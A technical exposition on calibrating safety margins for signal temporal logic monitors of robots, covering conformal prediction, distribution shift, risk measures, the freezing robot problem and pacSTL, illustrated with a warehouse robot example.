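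One large error anywhere in the run determines this score, so the least accurate predicate sets the margin for all of them. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) reduce this effect by dividing each error by a scale, which is the largest error for the same predicate and instant in a separate set of runs. Suppose the scale is 0.15 m for every clearance reading and 0.05 m for every dock reading, and the conformal bound on the scaled score is 1.2. Multiplying each scale by the bound gives margins of 0.18 m for clearance and 0.06 m for docking.

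### Predicates or the whole formula

The designer can also calibrate the robustness degree directly instead of the predicates. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches for a monitor that watches the beginning of a run and predicts the rest with a recurrent neural network.

The direct method gives each calibration run the score ρ̂ − ρ, the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. The conformal rule turns these scores into a margin C, and the monitor accepts a new run if ρ̂ > C. The indirect method bounds the error in the predicted state at each future step. It then finds the lowest value each predicate can take within those bounds and evaluates the formula on these values.

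The direct method can produce a smaller margin because it ignores errors that don't affect the robustness. Suppose the warehouse clearance reading is 0.3 m too high at second 0 and 0.08 m too high at second 3, and all other errors are smaller than 0.08 m. The largest predicate error is 0.3 m. But the reading at second 3 determines the robustness, which is computed as 0.2 m when the true value is 0.12 m, so the direct score is 0.08 m. Since the error in the robustness never exceeds the largest unscaled predicate error, the direct method never gives a larger margin than calibrating with that predicate error on the same runs.

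The indirect method of Lindemann and colleagues also needs more data for long formulas. It calibrates each of the H future steps separately and allows each a failure probability of α/H, so that the total is at most α. For α = 0.05 and 200 steps, the allowance is 0.00025 per step, so a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The later method of Zhao and colleagues avoids this by scoring each run once.

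Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay at or above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. The indirect method divided the 5% allowed failure probability across the 200 steps, leaving 0.00025 for each. With 5,680 calibration flights, this gave a conformal rank of 5,680, so the method had to use the largest recorded error at every step. The direct method used the 5,397th smallest score. In 96 of 100 test flights, the predicted robustness exceeded the actual robustness by no more than the direct margin, close to the 95% target. Neither method accepted a flight that fell below 750 m, but the indirect method gave lower estimates of robustness.

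The simulated car in a long left turn had only 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect method. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre and, after drifting 1.25 or more from it, return within 5 seconds and stay close for another 5 seconds. One controller imitated expert driving, and the other used a learned control barrier function.

| Requirement | Controller | Error within the margin (of 100 runs) | No false acceptance (of 100 runs) |
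|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the centre | Imitation | 95 | 99 |
| Stay near the centre | Barrier function | 95 | 100 |
| Return after drifting | Imitation | 98 | 99 |
| Return after drifting | Barrier function | 92 | 98 |

A result of 92 out of 100 runs is not strong evidence against the 95% guarantee, because a shortfall of three runs can easily arise by chance. The last column counts a run as a success whenever the monitor did not accept it, so it doesn't show what share of the accepted runs were safe.

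A direct margin applies only to the formula the designer calibrated. If the warehouse adds a speed rule, the designer must recompute every score using the true speeds. Predicate margins remain valid for other formulas that use the same predicates at the same instants with the same polarity. They also show which requirement is closest to failing, so the robot can change that part of its plan.

### When only labels are available

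Both kinds of score require the true value of the predicates or the formula. But the designer of a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets may know only which runs ended in a spill. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for formulas that a program learns from labelled recordings.

One method sets the margin m to the smallest absolute robustness among correctly classified runs in one part of the calibration data. A run in the other part scores 0 if its robustness has the right sign and is at least m from zero, 1 if its robustness is closer to zero than m, and more than 1 if its robustness has the wrong sign and is more than m from zero. A conformal procedure uses these scores to choose a set of labels for each new run, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. If the set contains both labels,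 the verdict is in effect undecided.

Multiplying all the robustness values by ten also multiplies m by ten, so the label sets don't change. The method therefore works with a classifier whose score has no physical unit, but it can't provide an ε in metres.

The guarantee is also an average over good and bad runs. If only 4% of runs end in a spill, a method that labels every run "safe" is right 96% of the time. A designer who mainly wants to avoid missed spills can calibrate on spills alone. With 39 recorded spills and α = 0.05, the robot accepts a new run only if its robustness is above the 38th smallest value among those spills. If past and future spills are exchangeable, the robot accepts at most 5% of future spills on average.

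### A margin that varies with uncertainty

The conformal margins so far are the same whether a person is in full view or half hidden. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, instead make the uncertainty part of the predicate. In their probabilistic signal temporal logic, a predicate holds at an instant if the probability that its condition is true exceeds a chosen level. With h ≥ 0 as the condition, this means

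P(h ≥ 0) > 1 − α.

The probability comes from a Bayesian model, which returns a distribution over possible values and updates it as the robot collects data. In the main example, the weights of a linear classifier have a Gaussian distribution. The classifier's output for an input x is then also Gaussian, with mean w̄ᵀx and variance xᵀΣx, where w̄ is the mean of the weights and Σ is their covariance matrix.

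For a Gaussian value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition at α = 0.05 becomes μ − 1.645σ > 0, so the margin is 1.645σ. Suppose the estimated clearance is 0.2 m above the limit. If the person is in full view and σ = 0.05 m, the margin is 0.08 m, so the predicate holds. If the person is half hidden and σ = 0.2 m, the margin is 0.33 m, so the predicate doesn't hold.

When the model is uncertain, a predicate and its negation can both be false. If "the person is near" has a probability of 50%, neither it nor "the person is not near" reaches 95%. "p or not p" can therefore be false in this logic, whereas interval STL would return "undecided".

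"Always" requires the predicate to pass the probability test at each instant, which is weaker than requiring it to hold throughout with 95% probability. To keep the total chance of failure over six instants within 5%, the designer can allow a 0.83% chance of failure at each one. For σ = 0.05 m, this stricter limit raises the margin from 0.08 m to 0.12 m.

These probabilities can be wrong. If a network misreads a person with high confidence, σ will be small when the margin should be large. Zhao and colleagues describe a way to vary the margin without relying on the model's probabilities. The designer divides each calibration run's score by a prediction of that score, applies the conformal rule to the ratios, and multiplies the resulting bound by the prediction for the new run. If the bound is 2.2, a predicted error of 0.05 m gives a margin of 0.11 m, and one of 0.2 m gives 0.44 m. If the predictions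 of the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds on average, but some margins will be needlessly large and others too small.

### Measuring the worst cases

A risk measure summarizes the bad end of a distribution in one number, such as value at risk, the loss that a system exceeds with only a given probability (say, 5%). *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) turns risk limits on linear predicates into stricter predicates on the system's average trajectory. The added margins account for the uncertainty, so a planner can treat the problem as ordinary STL.

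The paper applies this to a distributionally robust value at risk, which takes the worst case over a family of distributions. Suppose the family contains every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of falling kσ or more below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 5% gives k = √19, or about 4.36. The resulting margin does not require a Gaussian distribution, but it does require the correct mean and standard deviation. For σ = 0.05 m, it is 0.22 m, compared with 0.08 m for a Gaussian. The warehouse run has a robustness of 0.2 m, so it passes with the Gaussian margin but fails with the larger one.

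Value at risk shows where the worst 5% of cases begins but not how bad they are. Suppose two robots each violate the warehouse formula in 5 of 100 runs, one by 0.02 m every time and the other by 0.4 m. The second is far more dangerous, though both have the same failure rate. Conditional value at risk captures the difference by averaging over the worst 5%, which gives an average whole-run robustness of −0.02 m for the first robot and −0.4 m for the second.

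A margin based on the average of the largest 5% of errors is at least as large as one based on the smallest error in that 5%, but it is harder to estimate. If we used the worst 1% instead, 100 recorded runs would leave only one run to average, and a rare accident missing from the recordings could greatly change the result.

### Calibrating for changed conditions

The conformal guarantee can fail when conditions change after calibration. Zhao and colleagues show how much to enlarge the margin if the designer has an upper bound on the size of the change. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions.

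Let this distance be at most s. If the error stays within ε with probability 1 − α + s under the old conditions, it does so with probability at least 1 − α under the new ones. The designer therefore calibrates at the higher level, and the conformal rank becomes

⌈(1 − α + s)(n + 1)⌉.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest score if nothing changes, the 97th smallest if s = 0.02, and the largest if s = 0.04. If s = 0.05, no finite margin is possible, because the change alone could cause arbitrarily large errors in 5% of runs.

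Zhao and colleagues tested this on a recorded F-16 flight with random noise added to the altitude. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 ft in the calibration data and 3.5 ft in the test data. They estimated the shift between the two at 0.142. They aimed for 80% coverage, meaning the lower bound on robustness should hold in 80% of test flights. The direct method reached this target only with the enlarged margin. The predicate-based methods reached it without the enlargement because their margins were already larger than necessary.

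In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed and put it down. During calibration, the box started at a random point in a 20 cm square. For the test, the square moved 1 cm along each horizontal axis. The old and new squares overlap by (19/20)², or 90.25%, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is 0.0975. Because total variation distance depends on how much probability has moved and not on how far, this shift would rule out any finite margin at α = 0.05, even though moving the box by a centimetre may hardly affect the task.

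The test allowed a 20% failure rate, so a finite margin was still possible. Zhao and colleagues also measured the shift in the error scores, which is enough for the guarantee. This gave smaller estimates than measuring the shift in the starting positions, 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the predicate-based ones. But the estimates required 800 runs from the new conditions, and a designer with that many runs could calibrate on them directly. Zhao and colleagues used the estimates to check the theory, and they suggest treating the permitted shift as a tuning parameter in practice. For a warehouse, it seems better to record runs in each expected condition, such as day and night operation, and use the largest of the resulting margins.

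### Planners favour overestimated plans

A planner can invalidate a margin even when the warehouse doesn't change. Suppose it compares 20 plans with the same true robustness, and each has an independent 5% chance that ĥ overestimates its robustness by more than ε. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest overestimate. The chance that this plan's overestimate exceeds ε is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 plans, it is over 99%.

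A planner that follows gradients has the same problem if its predicate is learned. Zhang and colleagues move z towards a higher barrier value, but they compute the barrier from known obstacle positions, so a higher value means more real clearance. With a learned predicate, the same search would also move towards plans that the network wrongly rates as safe.

A worst-case bound remains valid when the planner selects the most promising plan, provided the bound holds for every state that any plan can reach. For a measured bound, the designer can include the planner in the calibration. In each run, the planner chooses a plan, the robot carries it out, and the designer scores the error for that plan. The scores then include the effect of the planner's selection. The designer has to repeat the calibration after any change to the planner, even one that only increases the number of plans it compares.

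Accepting only some runs is also a form of selection. Suppose the error exceeds ε in 5% of all runs, and the robot accepts only 10% of all runs. If the accepted runs include all of these overestimated runs, half of the accepted runs have an error larger than ε. A designer who wants a guarantee for accepted runs should therefore fix the acceptance rule first and calibrate only on runs that pass it.

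### Measuring from prediction to outcome

A robot that plans with a world model has to allow for prediction error as well as grounding error. The designer could bound each error separately and add the bounds, but the sum may be larger than necessary because the errors may partly cancel. Also, if each bound holds with 95% probability, their sum is only guaranteed to hold with 90% probability.

Measuring the total error is simpler. Before the robot moves, the designer computes ρ̂ from the world model's predicted latent states. After the run, the designer computes ρ from the distances measured by a laser scanner, and the score is ρ̂ − ρ. This is the direct method of Lindemann and colleagues with a learned predicate. In their experiments, they took the true states from a simulator, so the error came only from prediction.

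The true robustness has to come from a separate instrument, because comparing the world model's prediction with the network's later reading shows no error if both are 0.25 m too high.

If the scanner has an accurate clock and takes readings much faster than the camera, the score also includes the effects of delayed readings and of movement between samples, so the designer doesn't have to add the allowances Lτ and LΔ/2 separately.

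### A margin for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot evaluates its formula before setting off, using readings predicted at 0.1-second intervals over the next five seconds. Its planner compares 20 plans and picks the one with the highest ρ̂. Under the designer's provisional rule, the robot sets off if the chosen plan scores at least 0.15 m and otherwise waits.

The designer then records 199 accepted runs during normal work, with a laser scanner measuring the true distances. Each run comes from a different trip, since two runs from the same trip would probably have similar errors. The scanner stops the robot if it gets within 0.3 m of a person. The designer counts the score of a stopped run as infinite, because nobody knows how close the robot would have come. This can raise the margin but never lower it.

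Suppose the sorted values of ρ̂ − ρ include the following.

| Rank among the 199 scores | 100 | 180 | 190 | 194 | 198 | 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (m) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

At α = 0.05 the conformal rank is 0.95 × 200 = 190, so ε = 0.11 m. This is below the cut-off of 0.15 m, so the provisional rule is sound. If future runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, an accepted run has at least a 95% probability of satisfying the formula with at least 0.04 m to spare. A plan with ρ̂ = 0.2 m, like the example run, is acceptable.

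To allow for a shift of 0.02, the designer uses the 194th score, 0.14 m, and the rule is still sound. For a shift of 0.04, the designer uses the 198th score, 0.22 m, which is above the cut-off. The designer would have to raise the cut-off, perhaps to 0.25 m, and record new runs, because choosing a cut-off to suit the old scores would undermine the guarantee. With a cut-off of 0.25 m, the robot would reject the plan with ρ̂ = 0.2 m.

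A 5% failure rate may be too high for a robot that works near people. At 200 trips a day, about ten could have an error above 0.11 m, although only those with an error larger than their own ρ̂ would violate the formula. Reducing α to 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration runs, and with exactly 999 the margin would be the largest error recorded. At ten usable runs a day, this would take 100 days, and the warehouse layout or the robot's software may change in that time.

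## What a margin costs in usefulness

A margin prevents a robot from doing some work it could have done safely. An extra 0.1 m of margin can add a few centimetres to the robot's path on an open floor, but in a corridor it can prevent the robot from completing the task at all.

### Counting the cost

A designer can measure the cost in several ways:

- Safe runs refused: the share of runs that satisfy the formula but score below the margin.
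- Undecided verdicts: the share of runs for which the monitor can prove neither satisfaction nor violation.
- Infeasible tasks: the share of tasks for which no plan reaches the margin.
- Extra time or distance, compared with the best plan without a margin.
- False alarms: the share of alarms raised by runs that were in fact safe.

A refused plan leaves no evidence of whether it was safe. To find out, the designer can run a supervised trial in which the robot carries out every plan, whatever its score, while a laser scanner measures the true clearance and stops the robot if it gets dangerously close. The designer can then try any margin on the recorded scores. Suppose 180 of 200 such runs kept the required clearance and 20 did not.

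| Margin (m) | Safe runs refused (of 180) | Unsafe runs accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 88 | 0 |

Raising the margin from 0.15 to 0.25 m rejects 41 more safe runs and catches no more unsafe ones, since the 0.15 m margin already catches all 20. This is only weak evidence that 0.15 m is enough, because a margin that misses 13% of unsafe runs in general would still have a 6% chance of catching all 20.

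The way a formula is written can limit its robustness, and a margin above that limit makes the task infeasible. The distance g to the dock can't be negative, so the dock value 0.3 − g never exceeds 0.3 m, and neither does the true robustness of the whole warehouse formula. With accurate readings, no run would satisfy a margin above 0.3 m, even if the robot parked perfectly and met nobody.

False alarms are a problem because unsafe trips are rare. Suppose two of a day's 200 trips are unsafe, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever it can't prove that a trip is safe. If it flags both of these and 20% of the safe trips, the operators get about 42 alarms a day, of which two are real. An operator who checks twenty alarms in a row and finds nothing wrong has good reason to stop checking. It seems better to raise an alarm only when the verdict is "violated" and to have the robot wait or replan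 when it is undecided.

### Where undecided verdicts come from

If every reading has the same error bound ε, the interval for the whole formula is [ρ̂ − ε, ρ̂ + ε]. It contains both negative and non-negative values exactly when

−ε ≤ ρ̂ < ε.

The undecided share is therefore the share of runs whose robustness is within about ε of zero. It depends on where the robot works and how accurate its network is. Suppose robustness for the clearance rule is spread evenly from −0.2 to 1.8 m in an open hall, and from −0.2 to 0.3 m in narrow aisles.

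| Error bound ε (m) | Undecided in the hall | Undecided in the aisles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15% | 60% |
| 0.075 | 7.5% | 30% |

Halving the network's error halves the share of undecided verdicts in both the hall and the aisles. But even with the better network, the aisles produce twice as many undecided verdicts as the hall did with the worse one.

The monitor can also reject a run whose true robustness is above ε. If the true value is 0.25 m and the reading is 0.15 m too low, ρ̂ is only 0.1 m, so the monitor rejects the run. A run is certain to pass only if its true robustness is at least 2ε.

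The planner also affects the undecided share. A planner that finds the shortest permitted route will leave only the minimum clearance, so many of its plans will have ρ̂ close to 0. If the planner accounts for the margin, it targets ρ̂ = ε instead, and the robot drives a slightly longer route that the monitor accepts.

### A corridor and an open floor

Suppose a person 0.5 m wide stands against one wall of a 1.8 m corridor, and a robot 0.6 m wide has to get past with 0.5 m to spare. If the robot hugs the opposite wall, the clearance is

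1.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7 m,

so the robustness can be at most 0.2 m. With a margin of 0.15 m, the robot needs 0.65 m and can pass with 5 cm between itself and the wall. With a margin of 0.25 m it needs 0.75 m, which the corridor doesn't have, so it has to wait until the person moves.

Even with the 0.15 m margin, the robot gets through only if the reading is good enough. If the network underestimates the clearance by 0.1 m, ρ̂ is at most 0.1 m and the robot stops. The robot is sure to pass only if the corridor is at least 1.6 m + 2ε wide, so for this corridor ε can be no more than 0.1 m.

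On an open floor, the same margins barely lengthen the route. Suppose the person stands halfway along a straight 10 m route, and both the person and the robot are round. The shortest route that keeps 0.5 m clear is 10.22 m long. A margin of 0.15 m lengthens it to 10.29 m, and one of 0.25 m to 10.34 m. Averaging over all trips can obscure the effect in the corridor. If one trip in fifty uses the corridor, the average completed trip is hardly any longer, but the shelves at the far end may get no deliveries.

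### The freezing robot problem

People move, so a planner has to leave more room around their predicted positions than around their present ones. This can lead to what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres even though a usable path typically exists.

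Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with 2.5 m between them. The robot needs 1.6 m to pass between them, 0.6 m for its body and 0.5 m on each side. If the uncertainty about each person's position grows by 0.2 m for every second of prediction, the usable gap shrinks by 0.4 m per second and is predicted to be too narrow beyond 2.25 seconds ahead. If the robot and the people are due to meet in 3 seconds, the robot stops in front of a gap that it could probably have used. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that with many people, overly cautious predictions can together block every path.

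A smaller error bound would help these two people and the robot, but Trautman argues that it doesn't solve the problem. If the two walk 1 m apart and hold their course, the robot has no permitted path between them even when ε is zero. The floor area is fixed and each extra person takes up some of it, so even a planner with perfect predictions freezes in a dense enough crowd. Such a planner doesn't account for people making room for one another.

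Trautman's planner treats the robot and the people as one group and gives a low probability to any set of paths that brings two of them too close. He compared it with other planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. His thesis reports that the cooperative planner performed about as well as human remote operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives the density as 0.8 people per square metre.

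Excessive caution can make a robot less safe as well as slower. In one cafeteria run, the robot didn't predict that anyone would make way, so it took a wide detour around the crowd and hit a wall.

A robot also loses usefulness well before it freezes. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and freezing only from 0.55. They illustrate the cause with a doorway just wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass together. A planner that predicts the pedestrian's path first, ignoring the robot's influence on it, finds no room and makes the robot dodge. A planner that predicts both paths together, but assumes people are as flexible at a door as in open space, predicts that the pedestrian will rush through the gap and plans an equally aggressive move for the robot. When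 Sun and colleagues let the flexibility of both the robot and the pedestrian change near the door, the planner found a smooth path for both. This is a single worked example, and they don't present it as a test with real pedestrians.

A robot that relies on cooperation is safe only if people step aside. The designer therefore has to calibrate on encounters with people who are reacting to this robot, and give the robot a fallback for people who don't react.

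### Following distance and traffic flow

Larger safe gaps between cars mean fewer cars fit on the road. The RSS formula gave a gap of 56.5 m for two cars at 20 m/s. If all cars are 4.5 m long and keep exactly this gap, one lane carries 20 × 3,600 / (56.5 + 4.5), or about 1,180 cars an hour. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gap (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
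| Response time 1 s, own braking at least 4 m/s² | 56.5 | 1,180 |
| Response time 0.5 s | 40.4 | 1,600 |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 | 1,760 |
| 5 m added for error in the measured gap | 61.5 | 1,090 |

The allowance for measurement error reduces the flow by about 8%. Assuming better brakes raises it by almost half, so here the choice of assumptions affects the flow much more than the sensor does. *Traffic model by braking capability and response time* (2015) gives an observed maximum of around 2,500 vehicles an hour, which for a single lane at 20 m/s would mean gaps of only about 24 m. Drivers apparently don't allow for the worst case assumed in the first row.

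Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that allowing for the worst combination of vehicle, road and weather may severely restrict what a car can do, and still can't guarantee safety in some situations. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), the assumptions in the RSS parameters set the balance between safety and usefulness. There is no agreed right balance, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion* offers its values only as suggestions.

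Giving the car more options can reduce the usefulness lost to a margin without assuming better brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, points out that a car that may swerve as well as brake has a much weaker safety condition to meet. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, let cars negotiate who goes first, and report noticeably more successful lane changes than under RSS without giving up safety. However, swerving requires free space beside the car, and a negotiated gap depends on the other driver keeping to the agreement.

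### pacSTL: a wider interval that covers many formulas

The calibration method also affects how much a margin reduces usefulness. In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) accept a wider robustness interval in return for a guarantee that they can reuse when the formula changes. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a kind that involves two probabilities.

Krasowski and colleagues' main example is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, random starting states and random disturbances. They simulated 1,500 flights and, at each time step, fitted an ellipsoid to the states the flights had reached. These ellipsoids, called reachable sets, form a tube through time. They then simulated 1,500 more flights and used the number that left the tube to bound the probability that a new flight will leave it. The bound was 0.0912, so a new flight stays inside the tube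 throughout with a probability of at least about 91%. The chance that a lucky set of test flights made this bound too low is at most 10⁻⁹.

Unlike a conformal guarantee, which is an average over calibration sets, this guarantee applies to the designer's particular set, except with that tiny probability. Such high confidence requires a larger failure bound. Even if no test flight had left the tube, the bound would have been about 0.014, because a system with that failure rate has about a 10⁻⁹ chance of completing 1,500 flights without a failure.

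For each predicate and time step, the program then finds the lowest and highest values that the predicate function takes in the ellipsoid. For a limit on height, these occur at the ellipsoid's top and bottom. Interval STL combines these values into a robustness interval for the whole formula. Every flight inside the tube has a robustness inside this interval, so the interval contains the flight's true robustness at least as often as the tube contains the flight.

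Krasowski and colleagues compared pacSTL with a direct bound on the robustness degree, using a quadrotor. The quadrotor had to stay at or below 1.5 m, stay at or above 0.85 m from some moment in the first second onwards, and always keep either its speed or its rotation rate low.

| Method | Robustness interval | Failure bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacSTL | [0.0350, 0.1305] | 0.0912 | 0.4 |
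| Direct | [0.0631, 0.1195] | 0.0222 | 6.6 |

Both intervals are above zero, so both methods prove that the requirement holds, each with its own probability. But a designer who wanted an extra margin of 0.05 could accept the quadrotor only on the direct result. The pacSTL interval is wider because an ellipsoid includes states that no flight reached, and because interval STL can combine extreme values that never occur in the same flight. In a check with 150,000 new flights, all had robustness inside the pacSTL interval, although the failure bound allowed about 13,700 outside it.

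The difference in speed is smaller than the reported times suggest. The direct method spent 6.1 of its 6.6 seconds simulating flights. Building pacSTL's tube takes just as many flights, but its reported 0.4 seconds covers only evaluating the formula. Once the flights exist, each method needs about half a second. Krasowski and colleagues stress that pacSTL needs no new samples when the specification changes, for example when the minimum height becomes 0.95 m. A designer who had stored the full flights could also recalculate their robustness under the new formula, so this alone doesn't show that pacSTL is better.

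The stronger argument for the tube is that its guarantee, like that of predicate margins, covers many formulas at once, including any the designer writes after seeing the results. With the direct method, the failure bounds of separate formulas add up. Five formulas at 0.0222 each have a combined bound of 0.111, which is worse than the tube's 0.0912. The direct method is clearly better for one fixed requirement, but the tube soon becomes better if the list of requirements is long or changing.

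In the second test, two ships met head-on. A ship's motion in this model doesn't depend on its position or heading, so the program can compute a tube for the other ship in advance, then shift and rotate it to fit each encounter. A check took 82 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run during the voyage. The tube's failure bound was 0.0412.

The ship formula describes danger. It is true if, throughout the next 2.5 seconds, the other ship is ahead and closing fast enough to cause a collision within a set time, so an undecided verdict means there may be danger. In two simulated runs, the ship began to evade as soon as the upper end of the interval became positive. In the other two, it waited until the whole interval was positive. The cautious runs took 142 time steps and the others 147, so caution added no time here, perhaps because an earlier turn can be gentler. But all four runs were real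 head-on encounters, so they don't show how often a cautious ship would turn away from a ship that would have passed safely.

pacSTL is harder to use with a learned predicate. Finding the exact lowest and highest values is practical for linear and quadratic functions on convex sets such as ellipsoids, but not in general for a neural network. A designer could get around this by treating the grounding error e as an extra state variable and measuring it in every sampled run. The true predicate value is then ĥ − e, which is linear in both.

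### Better information at the same failure rate

Kim and colleagues' bottle experiment shows how much usefulness a robot can lose because its world model lacks information. The robot poured only if the predicted probability of a spill was below a cut-off. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set each world model's cut-off, aiming to let through about 12% of them. The model with only colour images had given many real spills a low probability, so its cut-off had to be 0.02. The model that also had a touch sensor could use 0.24. They then ran 50 trials with each combination of model and bottle.

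| Bottle | Poured, colour only | Poured, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring is a failure) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (pouring is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both models failed equally often with the full bottle, but the colour-only model also blocked 82% of the harmless pours. No other cut-off would have solved this. The colour-only model could hardly tell the two bottles apart, so a looser cut-off would have allowed more pours from both.

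In the wax experiment, the lost usefulness can be measured in degrees. Kim and colleagues also trained a model that took only colour images as input but had to reconstruct infrared images during training. Its controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials, as did the controller with an infrared camera. But it stepped in at about 67 °C on average, compared with 71 °C for the infrared one, when the limit was 72 °C. (These temperatures assume that the reported pixel intensities rise linearly with temperature.) The robot learned how to prevent overheating, but without the infrared camera it still couldn't determine when it had to act, and it often acted too early.

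### Calibrating all time steps together

A designer can sometimes shrink the margin without a better sensor. Step-by-step calibration is wasteful, since 95% coverage over 20 steps requires 99.75% at each. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, instead score each run once, with a scaled maximum like the one described earlier,

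R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t and w_t is a positive weight. If the conformal rule gives the bound C for R, then with the chosen probability the error is at most C/w_t at every step of a new run.

The weights matter because predictions get worse further ahead. Suppose the largest errors to cover are 0.1 m at the first step and 0.4 m at the second. With equal weights, both steps get a margin of 0.4 m. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both weighted errors are 0.08 m, so C = 0.08 m and the margins are 0.1 m and 0.4 m. Cleaveland and colleagues use an optimization program to find the weights that make C smallest on one set of recorded runs. They then calculate the final C on a separate set, so the guarantee holds even if the weights are poor.

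Tests of the method used simulated pedestrians and the altitude of a simulated F-16, each over 2.5 seconds with a 95% target. For the pedestrians, the predicted regions contained the whole path in 95.6% of cases, compared with 99.5% for step-by-step calibration. For the F-16, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. Step-by-step calibration exceeded the target by more than four percentage points in both tests, but its regions were larger, which would leave a robot less room to move. The size difference was greater for the pedestrians, probably because a few of their prediction errors were very large and the step-by-step method's 99.75% requirement has to cover them.

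Using more runs to choose the weights made the regions slightly smaller. But it left fewer runs for the final calibration, so the actual coverage varied more between calibrations.

### Using the margin only where it is needed

A margin that varies with the predicted error can let the robot use the corridor again. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.11 m for a small predicted error and 0.44 m for a large one. The corridor allows a robustness of up to 0.2 m, so the robot could pass a person in full view but would wait for one who was half hidden. The 95% guarantee still holds on average, provided the designer fixes the rule for predicting errors before calibrating. To guarantee 95% in corridors alone, the designer has to calibrate separately on corridor runs.

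The designer could also train the network to be most accurate near the threshold by giving extra weight to training images with a true clearance between, say, 0.3 and 0.8 m. This seems sensible because an error at 3 m rarely changes a verdict. But the calibrated margin could grow if the extra weight made the network less accurate at 3 m, because the usual score for a run is its largest error anywhere.

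The designer can prevent this by limiting all predicate values, true and estimated, to the range from −c to c before calculating the errors. Like applying the tanh function, limiting commutes with minimum, maximum and negation, so the limited formula has the same verdict. With c = 0.5 m, a reading of 2.0 m for a true clearance of 1.2 m no longer counts as an error, because the predicate values of 1.5 and 0.7 m both become 0.5 m. A reading of 2.0 m for a true clearance of 0.45 m still gives an error of 0.55 m. Limiting never increases a positive margin, and the conformal guarantee remains valid if both calibration and operation use limited values. The limit c must be larger than the margin, or no run could pass.

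Runs that remain undecided can go to a slower check. The exact solver described earlier removes the extra width from the interval calculation, and it keeps the guarantee because it uses the same error bounds. It can't help in the corridor, where the readings are consistent with both outcomes. There the robot needs new information, for example from a laser scan. If the designer has shown that, over all runs, the camera and the laser each have at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding their error bounds, the chance that either check wrongly accepts a run is at most 5%.

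The average delay depends on the share of runs that are undecided. If the laser scan takes 3 seconds, it adds an average of 0.45 seconds per run in the open hall, where 15% of runs are undecided, and 1.8 seconds in the narrow aisles, where 60% are.

Repeating the camera reading until one passes would be quicker, but it breaks the guarantee for the same reason that picking the highest-scoring of many plans does. A designer who allows repeated readings should fix their number in advance and calibrate on the highest score among them, since the robot will act on that score.
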